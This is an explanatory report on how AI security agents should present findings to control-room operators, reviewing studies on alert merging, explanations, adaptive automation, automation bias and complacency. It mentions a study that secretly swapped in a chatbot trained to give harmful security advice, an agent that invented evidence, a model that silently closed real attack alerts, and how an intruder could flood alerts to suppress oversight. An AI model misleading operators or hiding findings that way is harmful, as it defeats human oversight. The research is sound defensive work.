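In the formaldehyde experiments, some people overlooked correct advice and others thought it conflicted with the procedure. A clearer layout or better timing might have helped them, but more accurate advice wouldn't have. Most of the evidence on layout comes from security operations centres. The evidence on timing comes from an air traffic control experiment and a proposal for submarines.

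### A cluttered report

This is an invented version of the report that reaches the night operator at the waterworks at 02:17:

> SECURITY NOTIFICATION 4 OF 6. Severity: high. Confidence: 0.87. At 02:14:09 network monitoring detected an anomalous engineering write from host CTR-LT-07 to controller PS3-PLC-02. Notifications 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 may relate to the same activity. The credential agent confirmed a valid password, which is consistent with legitimate use but does not rule out theft. The calendar agent found no matching work order, but the calendar may be incomplete. The configuration agent compared the running program with the stored copy and found 1,203 of 1,204 blocks identical. The remaining block holds the high-pressure trip parameter (old value 6.0 bar, new value 9.5 bar). The activity is likely malicious, but a benign explanation is possible. The operator should consider isolating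 the source host and reverting the parameter. Reasoning trace: 14 pages.

With five more notifications waiting, the operator has to read about 90 words before learning that somebody has changed a pressure limit, and the text never mentions pump 3 by name. Everything in the report is accurate, and a security analyst might want most of it.

### Merging and ranking

Merging combines all the alerts from one suspected attack into a single incident. Here it would replace six notifications with one and save the operator from working out which ones describe the same login. It can also reveal an attack that no single alert would show. Conklin and colleagues give the example of a slow series of medium-severity alerts across different parts of a ship's network, which an overloaded sailor may never connect.

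An agent may wrongly merge alerts from separate events. If it adds a second intruder's login to the contractor's incident because both happened at night, the operator will close two events with one decision. The operator may also never look at alerts that the agent adds to an incident after it is closed. A merged report should therefore show how many alerts it contains and when the latest one arrived.

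Ranking saves the operator from deciding what to read first. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how much this helps, in a Microsoft trial of the company's own agent. The agent sorts suspicious emails that employees have reported. Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails, five of them malicious:

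- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and had no help.
- 59 saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
- 56 had the same sorted order and also saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations.

The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without help. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never open the emails it clears. The gain fell to 3.1 times when Bono assumed that a fifth of the emails were malicious, that the agent caught 80% of them, and that 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious.

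Bono compares the groups and attributes 78% to 87% of the gain to showing analysts only the flagged emails, and the other 13% to 22% to the verdicts and explanations. Among analysts who worked through the whole queue, those with verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than those without help, but about the same total time.

Hiding the lower-ranked items also hides the agent's mistakes. Bono planted one malicious email in each queue and presented it as cleared by the agent, with a plausible explanation borrowed from a harmless email. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent's help. Bono concludes that showing people the cleared emails does little good, since they tend to agree with the agent.

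That conclusion goes too far for a control room. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had missed, and they would have caught none if the emails had been hidden. If an agent misses one attack in five, showing people the items it cleared would catch about another 11% of all attacks. In Bono's trial, reviewing those items would have taken roughly 70% of the analysts' time. That is probably too much time to spend on junk mail, but a water company might want its security team to check at least a sample.

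The items in a ranked list also move as new reports arrive. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with eight oil and gas operators, recommends that displays adapt only in limited, predictable ways. It cites research in which temporary menus caused higher cognitive load than fixed ones. A new report therefore shouldn't push the one an operator is reading down the screen.

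### Evidence before a recommendation

A report can begin with what the agent found or with what the operator should do. Starting with the evidence saves the operator from searching for it and lets them form a view before they see the proposed action. But the agent still chooses which evidence to show, and that choice can hide an innocent explanation as effectively as a one-sided verdict can.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) advises showing analysts evidence rather than recommendations. The study covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, most often what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts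 want help understanding the evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves.

They may be right, but these analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict. The model had no access to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed for one. One analyst also sent about 600 of the queries. Singh and colleagues didn't measure speed or accuracy, and they leave a direct comparison of evidence and recommendations to future research. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, says in its announcement *AI cybersecurity study* that the next phase will cover two years of use and look at analysts' experiences.

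A newer field study gives better evidence because its agent could search the records itself. For Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre and helped build an agent there. Six other analysts then used it on 108 real tickets, each of which dealt with an alert. The agent drafted a report for each ticket, and the researchers compared it with the one the analyst eventually filed:

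| Part of the agent's draft | Share of tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommendation, including "do nothing" | 69% |

On 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's proposed action and recommended none, usually leaving most of the investigation unchanged. These analysts accepted the agent's evidence more readily than its judgement, which fits Singh's conclusion. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the figures only show what analysts were willing to sign, and the analysts may sometimes have been wrong to overrule the agent.

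The analysts also cared about the form of the evidence. At first the agent described its search results in text, and the analysts wouldn't accept these descriptions even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source's own page, which the text-only language model couldn't have invented. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it. Some of that increase may have come from familiarity or other improvements, but the researchers noticed a clear change in the analysts' attitude.

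A screenshot would be less reassuring at the waterworks. It would prove the agent had not made up a pressure reading, but the reading could still be false if the intruder controlled its source.

Some designs leave out the verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that instead suggests what else an analyst should look at. In simulations, the tool often added types of evidence that the simulated analysts had not collected. These suggestions could help an operator who has time to investigate, but they add reading for one who doesn't.

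Putting the evidence first is also wrong when there are only seconds to act and the correct response is clear. In an aircraft collision warning, the pilot hears an instruction to climb or descend and gets the explanation later. Security events rarely have such a clear response.

### Stating uncertainty

The cluttered report contains five statements of doubt but no guidance on how the operator can resolve it. The confidence score of 0.87 is unclear because it could refer to the login, the intent behind it or the danger to the pump. Few control rooms have seen enough attacks to check whether about 87 of every 100 events with that score turn out to be hostile, as they should if the score is accurate.

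Banstola's study shows how readers may respond to a vague hedge. The agent gave an uncertain verdict on 40 tickets. Analysts closed 26 as harmless, left 12 as uncertain and judged two malicious. Fifteen of those closed as harmless were alerts about a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices. Each alert looked strange in isolation, but the analysts knew the activity was normal on campus.

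The agent lacked local knowledge in those cases, so its caution was reasonable, but its hedge would have been more useful if it had named the missing fact. At the waterworks, the phrase "a benign explanation remains possible" left the operator to work out what that explanation might be. If the agent had instead asked whether the day shift expected a contractor, the operator could have found out with one telephone call.

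Analysts also deleted the agent's stated doubt from about a quarter of all the reports before filing them. This shortens the report, but the next reader sees a firm conclusion and may not realise that anyone was unsure. In a control room, that reader could be the morning shift, so the log should keep the original doubt and what the operator did to settle it.

### Opening the reasoning trace in stages

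Few operators will read a 14-page reasoning trace while filling a reservoir. A staged report shows the conclusion first, then a short explanation if the operator asks for it, and finally the full trace. This spares operators most of the reading, but an error deep in the trace will stay hidden unless somebody reads that far.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared staged explanations with three other styles. The other three were a bar showing the AI's confidence, an explanation of two or three sentences, and a "what-if" panel showing how the result would change with different facts, for example if the sender's address weren't on a list of known threats. The staged version showed the confidence bar first, with the explanation behind a button. Twelve security analysts and twelve students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each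 style.

| | Confidence bar | Short explanation | What-if panel | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| NASA-TLX score | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed decision after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The explanation styles that led to the most accurate decisions also had the highest load scores. The what-if panel's load score was about 21 points higher than the confidence bar's, probably because people had to imagine alternatives and move sliders. Staged explanations led to a lower load than the what-if panel and decisions that were at least as accurate, so they were the best choice in this experiment.

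Every participant had some form of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation adds load compared with having none. It does suggest that explanations add more load when they take more work to use. Each alert took about 20 seconds, and the difference could be larger for reports that take several minutes.

Some of Rajhans's other conclusions have weaker support, and she works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. She describes the 23% of decisions that changed as justified, but her definition counts any change, including one from right to wrong. She also writes that simple "high risk" and "low risk" labels led to hasty decisions, although the experiment deliberately avoided them.

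Even a well-staged trace may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. A link from each claim to the record behind it is probably more useful than a longer trace. In Banstola's study, the agent once named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or in any search result. The address looked like the other evidence, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where it had come from. If the other claims had been linked to their records, the missing link would have been obvious.

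### The same report, shortened

With these changes, the night operator's report could look like this:

> **Pump 3: someone raised the shut-off pressure from 6.0 to 9.5 bar at 02:14.**
>
> Pressure now reads 4.1 bar, through the controller that received the change.
>
> The command came from a contractor's laptop with a valid password. The maintenance calendar shows no job tonight.
>
> Probably hostile, but a contractor working late would look the same. Did the day shift expect one?
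>
> Proposed: block the laptop and restore 6.0 bar. Not checked: what else uses the laptop's connection.
>
> Open: records / six alerts / full trace

This version cuts the text from 130 words to about 80, but merging six notifications into one saves more time. The first line names the equipment and the change so the operator can decide whether to keep reading. The second warns that the current reading may be unreliable. The last line of text reminds the operator to check the connection before approving the block.

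The short report leaves out the names of the laptop and controller. The security team will need those names, so they belong in the records, where the operator can find them during a phone call.

The analysts in Banstola's study could write their own instructions for how the agent investigated and laid out its reports. When they did, their final reports matched the agent's draft more closely, with a median similarity of 98.2% compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. A control room should be more careful about personal layouts, because several people may have to read the same report during an emergency or at a change of shift. Operators could agree on one format instead.

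### Do analysts save time?

Such agents probably save analysts time, but the size of the saving is uncertain. Of Banstola's three most frequent users, one closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for the same work by hand. The second took a median of 7.6 minutes and had estimated about 15. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

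Banstola and colleagues estimate the time saved at 30% to 50%. The recorded times include interruptions, so the analysts may have saved more than the comparison suggests. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those that suited it, and people often misjudge how long their work takes. The study did not measure cognitive load.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, lists a 37% reduction in investigation time for a tool called HuntGPT, but notes that the tool's evaluation was limited in scale. Shorter investigations also don't necessarily reduce load. One of Banstola's analysts used the saved time to examine tickets in more depth, which may be a better use than closing more tickets.

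### When should the report interrupt?

A good report can still arrive at a bad time. The simplest rule is for the agent to wait until the operator finishes the current task, unless waiting could cause harm. At 02:17, pump 3's pressure looks normal, so a delay of a minute or two might seem safe, but waiting until the pumps stop at 02:40 would give the intruder another 23 minutes to send commands.

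Software can use several kinds of information to choose when to deliver a report. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes three possible triggers for changing how much help an operator gets. The first is an event that usually makes people busy, such as an equipment failure. The second is a drop in performance, although by then the operator is already struggling. The third is a signal from the body, which might give an earlier warning.

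### Using brain signals to switch support on

Aricò and colleagues tested the third option with 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse, who were finishing three years of training. Each student wore an EEG cap. The software first recorded three minutes of easy work and three of hard work, and learned how that student's brain activity differed between them. It then calculated a load index averaged over 30 seconds. When the index rose above the student's own threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

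- It showed only critical alerts.
- It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's area.
- It highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio.
- It marked possible collisions with a shrinking box in place of a blinking colour.

Each student worked through two similar 15-minute scenarios, one with this support available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The support switched on more often in heavy traffic, as intended. When it was available, the students' EEG index was lower during heavy traffic (p = 0.04), and they reacted faster over the whole scenario (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX scores were also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068).

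These results are encouraging, but one or more of the significant ones could be due to chance, because the paper reports seven statistical tests on 12 people and no p-value was below 0.03. The NASA-TLX result may have been weaker because students rated the whole scenario, including the easy part.

The larger problem is that no student had the support switched on all the time. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might reduce load whenever it happens, so the experiment can't show that timing it by EEG reduced load any further. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent support could leave controllers with too little to do, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't report whether students missed anything because the display had hidden it, which would be the most important result for security reports.

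Later research has focused on detecting load more accurately. The EEG software in Toulouse was right about 75% of the time on the calibration recordings. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ma and co-workers as evidence that combined bodily signals can identify load with more than 90% accuracy in a laboratory. But the newer method still needs body sensors and eye tracking, which control rooms may reject.

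### Using a submarine's telemetry instead

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating load from data that a submarine already records, so that nobody has to wear a sensor. Their example is a fire control technician, a sailor who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. In the proposal, the same sailor also watches a security display covering nearly a thousand devices on the ship's network. The system estimates the sailor's load from rules such as these:

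| What the submarine records | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| Torpedo in the water, person overboard or weapon powered | High |
| At periscope depth or travelling on the surface | High |
| On the surface to communicate, or in dock | Medium |
| Deep underwater | Low |
| More than 15 tracked vessels | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |

The system separately estimates cyber exposure, which is the likelihood of current activity on the submarine's outside connections leading to a real cyber event. Exposure therefore rises when communications are active. The system also gives each finding a risk score, based partly on the AI's confidence and the length of its reasoning trace.

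A program called an allocator then compares these estimates and chooses one of four actions for each finding:

- Log the finding without showing it to the sailor.
- Ask the sailor to check the single riskiest step in the reasoning trace.
- Ask the sailor to audit the whole trace.
- Pass the finding to a cyber team on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The allocator uses the sailor's estimated capacity on the most valuable reviews first. As that capacity falls, a finding has to be more serious to reach the sailor.

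Suppose the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection. Load is high and exposure is low, so the allocator raises the threshold for minor findings. A notice about outdated printer software goes straight to the log. Signs of hidden malware on a combat computer could still reach the sailor, but only as one highlighted step. Nobody on shore can help until the submarine can communicate again.

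During a routine communications period, the allocator lowers the threshold because the sailor has little else to do and the outside connections are active. An unfamiliar connection that might have gone to the log during the torpedo attack reaches the sailor with its full trace. If the finding is still unclear, the allocator can send it to shore.

The rules don't fully match this example. Conklin and colleagues describe a routine communications period as low load, but their table rates communicating on the surface as medium and periscope depth as high. They also argue that the conditions that make a sailor busy tend to cut off outside help. Emission limits can do this, but their depth rule implies the opposite. It assigns a low load to a submarine deep underwater, which can't easily reach shore, and a high load to one at periscope depth, which may be able to communicate.

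Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues describe the rules as candidates that need to be calibrated against recorded telemetry and people's actual review performance. They accept that the allocator would be little more than an ordinary risk-based filter if the telemetry adds no predictive value beyond the AI's own confidence.

### Does it go quiet when the stakes are highest?

Conklin and colleagues consider the objection that their allocator seems to quiet the security display at the busiest moments on a submarine, which are often when an intrusion would do the most damage. They reply that high load raises the threshold only for low-value findings, while high exposure lowers it however busy the sailor is.

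This is a good answer for an attack that arrives over an active connection, but it is less convincing for an intruder who got in earlier. Malicious software that came aboard in dock could start working while the submarine is deep and disconnected, when the exposure estimate is low. The reply also depends on the AI recognising which findings have low value, which is one of the judgements the sailor is there to check.

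How to handle an alert is least clear when load and exposure are both high, for example at periscope depth with communications active. Conklin and colleagues would choose between hiding the alert, interrupting the sailor and escalating based on how important the alert is and whether shore support is available. They don't say how much weight each factor should have.

They do require the system to keep every hidden finding for a later audit, and to have the sailor regularly review some findings that the AI could handle. These measures could reveal a pattern of mistakes, but an audit the next day would come too late to stop an attack during the torpedo evasion.

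An intruder might also manipulate the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals for this reason, but they include alert volume in their estimate of the sailor's capacity. Someone who triggered hundreds of harmless alerts could make the sailor appear overloaded and so raise the threshold for showing the next alert. Limiting how much alert volume can affect the estimate would reduce this risk.

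Conklin and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work in industrial control. At the waterworks, load might depend on how many pumps are changing state and how close the next deadline is, while exposure would rise whenever a contractor connects remotely. The laptop is connected at 02:17, so the report would probably interrupt the operator straight away. But an intruder who can change a pump's settings may also be able to falsify the readings used to estimate load, unless some of those readings come from equipment the intruder can't reach.

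## When does a lighter load lead to worse decisions?

Lowering the load can't be the only aim, because a control room could reduce the load from security reports to zero by switching the agent off. The operator also has to make good decisions with the information that is left. Those decisions can get worse if the agent removes something the operator needed to see, or if the operator stops checking the reports that remain.

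*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a language model that read security alerts and closed the ones it judged harmless. This cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about 3. But the model also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, which left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught with no alert in the queue. An operator working from that queue would have fewer alerts to review but no way to correct these mistakes, however carefully they read.

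### Four different failures

When reports do get through, the operator can still fail in several ways. These examples from the waterworks are invented:

- Automation bias means following an automated recommendation in place of checking the evidence. The agent proposes blocking the laptop, and the operator approves, although a note on the desk says that a contractor will finish late.
- Complacency means checking less because the system is usually right. After 200 correct reports, the operator no longer opens the records, and so doesn't notice that report 201 names the wrong pump.
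- An operator who is "out of the loop" loses situation awareness because the system does the work. An agent has been restoring altered limits by itself for months. When it crashes, the operator doesn't know which limits the pumps are running with.
- Vigilance declines during a long watch in which little happens. At 04:30, after five quiet hours, the operator overlooks a slow fall in the reservoir level that they would have caught at midnight.

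The remedies differ too. A break might help the tired operator, but it wouldn't help the one who believed the agent over the note.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate complacency from automation bias by the kind of automation error that exposes each. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency, because the operator has to notice the problem unaided. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. It found both in experts and novices.

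They also found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The best-known example is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

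Vigilance research began in the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed later experiments and found that people rate this kind of watching as demanding on NASA-TLX. An agent that leaves the operator with nothing to do but wait for its mistakes could therefore raise the load while appearing to remove work.

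### When automation stops working

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and co-workers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The work being automated has four stages: collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counts as more automated if it does more of one stage or takes over a later one.

For each outcome, the measure averaged was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is +1 if the outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

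| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked, but people with more of it did worse when it failed. The drop in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and workload rose in two of the 12 experiments. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effects, so a small but consistent loss would produce the same figure as a large one.

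Onnasch and her co-workers found the greatest harm where automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this line, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. At the waterworks, the agent would cross it by going from reporting that somebody changed the limit to proposing to block the laptop. But only two of the six experiments in that group seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is much less reliable than it looks.

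Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces. They did not find the trade-off in their own later study of nuclear operators in a realistic simulator, which is closer to a control room than most of the 18 experiments. "Failure" in the meta-analysis meant that the automation stopped and people had to take over. An agent that keeps running and gives a wrong verdict is a different problem, because the operator gets no signal to take over.

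### What people do with wrong advice

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a security event. Fifteen people were asked to set up a work computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

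Familiarity seems to have helped them spot bad advice. They were most suspicious of bad advice about screen locks and encryption, which clashed with what they knew or felt was right. But they generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because they already half believed the justification given, that a second program might catch what the first missed.

These figures probably overstate how much people trusted the chatbot. Participants were instructed to base their settings on its advice and had no internet access to check it. The title suggests that some followed the advice without believing it. If an operator approved a proposed action because the company expected approval, the log would look the same as if the operator had trusted the agent.

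In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation in this experiment but not in the second.

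| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When the students got no feedback, the model's record of wrong answers did not reduce its influence on them. Control rooms often get no feedback either. If the operator blocks the laptop and nothing further happens, nobody may ever find out whether the contractor was genuine. However, the study's questions were hard. People got only 47% of these two-choice questions right in a preliminary test, so the students had little knowledge with which to judge the model's argument. An operator who has run the same pumps for ten years has much more knowledge to draw on.

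Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each difference comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy, so the wrong ones did less harm than the full difference suggests. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than anyone would accept in a working system.

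### Checking that doesn't find the error

People can over-rely on AI agents even when they work hard at checking them, and still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

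A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new layout for checking an agent that operates a computer, which showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes the extra confidence for better checking.

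People also judge reports by the wrong features. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Operators could easily trust a short, confident report too much in the same way.

Agreement between the operator and the agent can also mislead. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of AI help depends partly on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a normal pressure reading is four times as likely on a harmless night as during an attack. The operator sees a normal reading and thinks the night is probably harmless, and the agent agrees based on the same reading. If the operator treats this agreement as independent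 support, they multiply the odds of a harmless night by 16 (4 × 4), when the single reading justifies multiplying them only by 4. If an intruder falsified the reading, both are wrong for the same reason. A report that lists the instruments it relied on would at least let the operator notice the overlap.

### A saving that costs three errors

In an invented example, an agent is right in 95 of 100 cases. An operator who checks every report fully spends 4 minutes on each and corrects 4 of the 5 errors. The company then introduces lighter reports that take 2 minutes each, and the operator corrects only 1 of the 5.

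| Per 100 reports (invented) | Full reports | Lighter reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 400 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Errors the agent makes | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the operator corrects | 4 | 1 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 1 | 4 |
| Reports the operator accepts | 96 | 99 |

The operator saves 200 minutes and lets through three more errors, which is about 67 minutes saved per extra error. That is a good trade if an error means a needless phone call, but a terrible one if it means a burst main. The company might not notice the extra errors, because most of what it can easily measure has improved. Reading time has halved, the operator probably reports less load, and acceptance has risen from 96% to 99%, which looks like growing confidence in a good tool.

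### Countermeasures and what they cost

One way to keep operators thinking is to ask for their judgement before showing them the agent's. This takes the most time, since operators have to investigate the event before getting any help, and wrong advice can still mislead them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's opinion. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, and by 9.6 among students. The gap between right and wrong advice was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment. This may be partly because people had already settled on an answer, but the tasks and participants differed too much to be sure.

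Users tend to dislike this kind of friction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several designs that made people think before they saw an AI's advice or while they waited for it. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Such designs have another drawback in security work. *ContextBuddy* cites research in which delaying the recommendation led some experienced people to rely on the AI too little. Operators should not have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice when a pump is about to fail, but requiring one might be reasonable for reports that can wait until morning.

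Under forced review, which is part of Conklin's submarine design, the operator fully checks a sample of cases. In the invented example, fully checking one lighter report in ten would add only 20 minutes per 100 reports. But those ten reports would contain half an error on average, and the operator would correct only about 0.3 more errors. The case for sampling therefore depends on whether it keeps operators in the habit of checking and on what the company learns about the agent's error rate.

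Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes planted among real reports. They can supply the feedback that made the difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because somebody knows the right answer. Airports do something similar when they insert images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags. There is a good reason for it. Wolfe and co-workers (2005) had people search artificial baggage images and found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. (Stanton's alarm experiment found no such effect, but its targets made up at least 2% of the alarms.)

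In a control room, a seeded report is riskier than a fake weapon. An operator who believes the report may block a connection or stop a pump, so the software has to intercept the action, and the operator still loses several minutes. Operators who know about the seeds may also mistake a real attack for a test. Planting errors during training avoids these problems. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this in a simulated process plant, where an automated aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the relevant readings than the others, but not all of them.

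Manual practice means doing the task without the agent from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as well established, and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. The added load is high but predictable, so a control room can schedule the practice for quiet shifts.

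Practice without feedback may not be enough, because people can repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong recommendations on one type, then classified more samples without it. The researchers expected them to keep making the AI's mistake, as people had in earlier work, and report that a warning about AI errors reduced this effect. A warning takes almost no time, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that instructions can't prevent automation bias, so it would be unwise to depend on a warning.

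A less demanding option is to show two possible answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong (the estimate was a gain of 5.3 points). At the waterworks, the report could give "contractor working late" and "intruder with a stolen password" equal space, which would add one line of reading.

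### The case for removing load

Heavy reports are less safe than this suggests. The operator in the invented example corrected 4 of 5 errors because they had 4 minutes for every report. An operator with 18 minutes an hour to spare, as in the earlier queue calculation, could fully read 4.5 of 12 reports, and would probably approve the rest without reading them fully or leave them in the queue.

Suppose the agent's errors are spread evenly among the reports. Reading 37.5% of the full reports would then correct 1.5 of every 5 errors. With 2-minute reports, the operator could read 75%, but at the poor correction rate in the example, that would correct only 0.75 of every 5. If the operator could spot 3 in 5 errors in the shorter reports, that would rise to 2.25, more than with the full reports. For an operator who can't finish the queue either way, halving the reading time corrects more errors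 overall if each reading still catches more than half as many as before.

The classic complacency experiment also supports this argument. The volunteers missed the automation's failures when they had other tasks to do, and caught nearly all of them when they didn't. Removing the other tasks would presumably have improved their checking more than any warning would have.

Making a report easier to check can also reduce deference to the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. These findings are another reason to keep the links to the records when shortening a report.

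Good assistance can improve people's decisions overall even if they sometimes accept its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Those with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unassisted reviewers would have avoided, but the benefit of its correct advice was greater than the harm from these errors. This result may not apply to control rooms, because reviewing court files is slower and calmer than running a waterworks, and a forged reading is harder to catch than a missing document.

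### Is the operator overloaded or over-relying?

An overloaded operator and a complacent one can look identical, since both approve a wrong report in 20 seconds. Changing the operator's other work while keeping the reports the same can help tell them apart. An overloaded operator should catch more wrong reports when somebody else takes over the telephone or the pumps. The extra time will make little difference to an operator who has stopped checking, and the misses will continue on quiet shifts.

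The effect of a lighter load also depends on what operators do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers with automation knew less about their surroundings than manual drivers if they took up other tasks, but could know more if they used the spare attention to watch the road. An operator who gains ten minutes from shorter reports might compare pump readings or do paperwork, and these would probably affect the next decision very differently.

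Evaluators can use simulator or control-room logs to see whether operators open the records behind a verdict when they have time. This is useful evidence, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* inspected a lot and still missed the defects. Finding out whether the checking works requires counting how many wrong reports operators catch on both busy and quiet shifts.

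## What does a design evaluation without operators show?

Designers often publish their results before involving operators, so those results can't show how many wrong reports operators would catch. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues did this with their supervisory agent for small modular reactors, which are compact nuclear reactors that one company might run as a fleet. They measured how well the agents found security problems in a simulated plant and how long each report took, but not what an operator did with a report.

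### The reactor design

A person sends a request through a gateway that checks their identity. The supervisory agent works out what they want and divides the job between two specialised agents, which can't contact each other directly. One has read-only access and looks for weaknesses in the simulated plant's code and network traffic. The other drafts a recovery plan based on industrial security standards.

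A separate agent, the safety auditor, then reviews the findings and removes any part of the analysis that looks unsafe. The supervisory agent delivers the rest as the final report. An operator could easily mistake a report with a missing part for a complete one, and the paper doesn't say whether the report mentions the removal.

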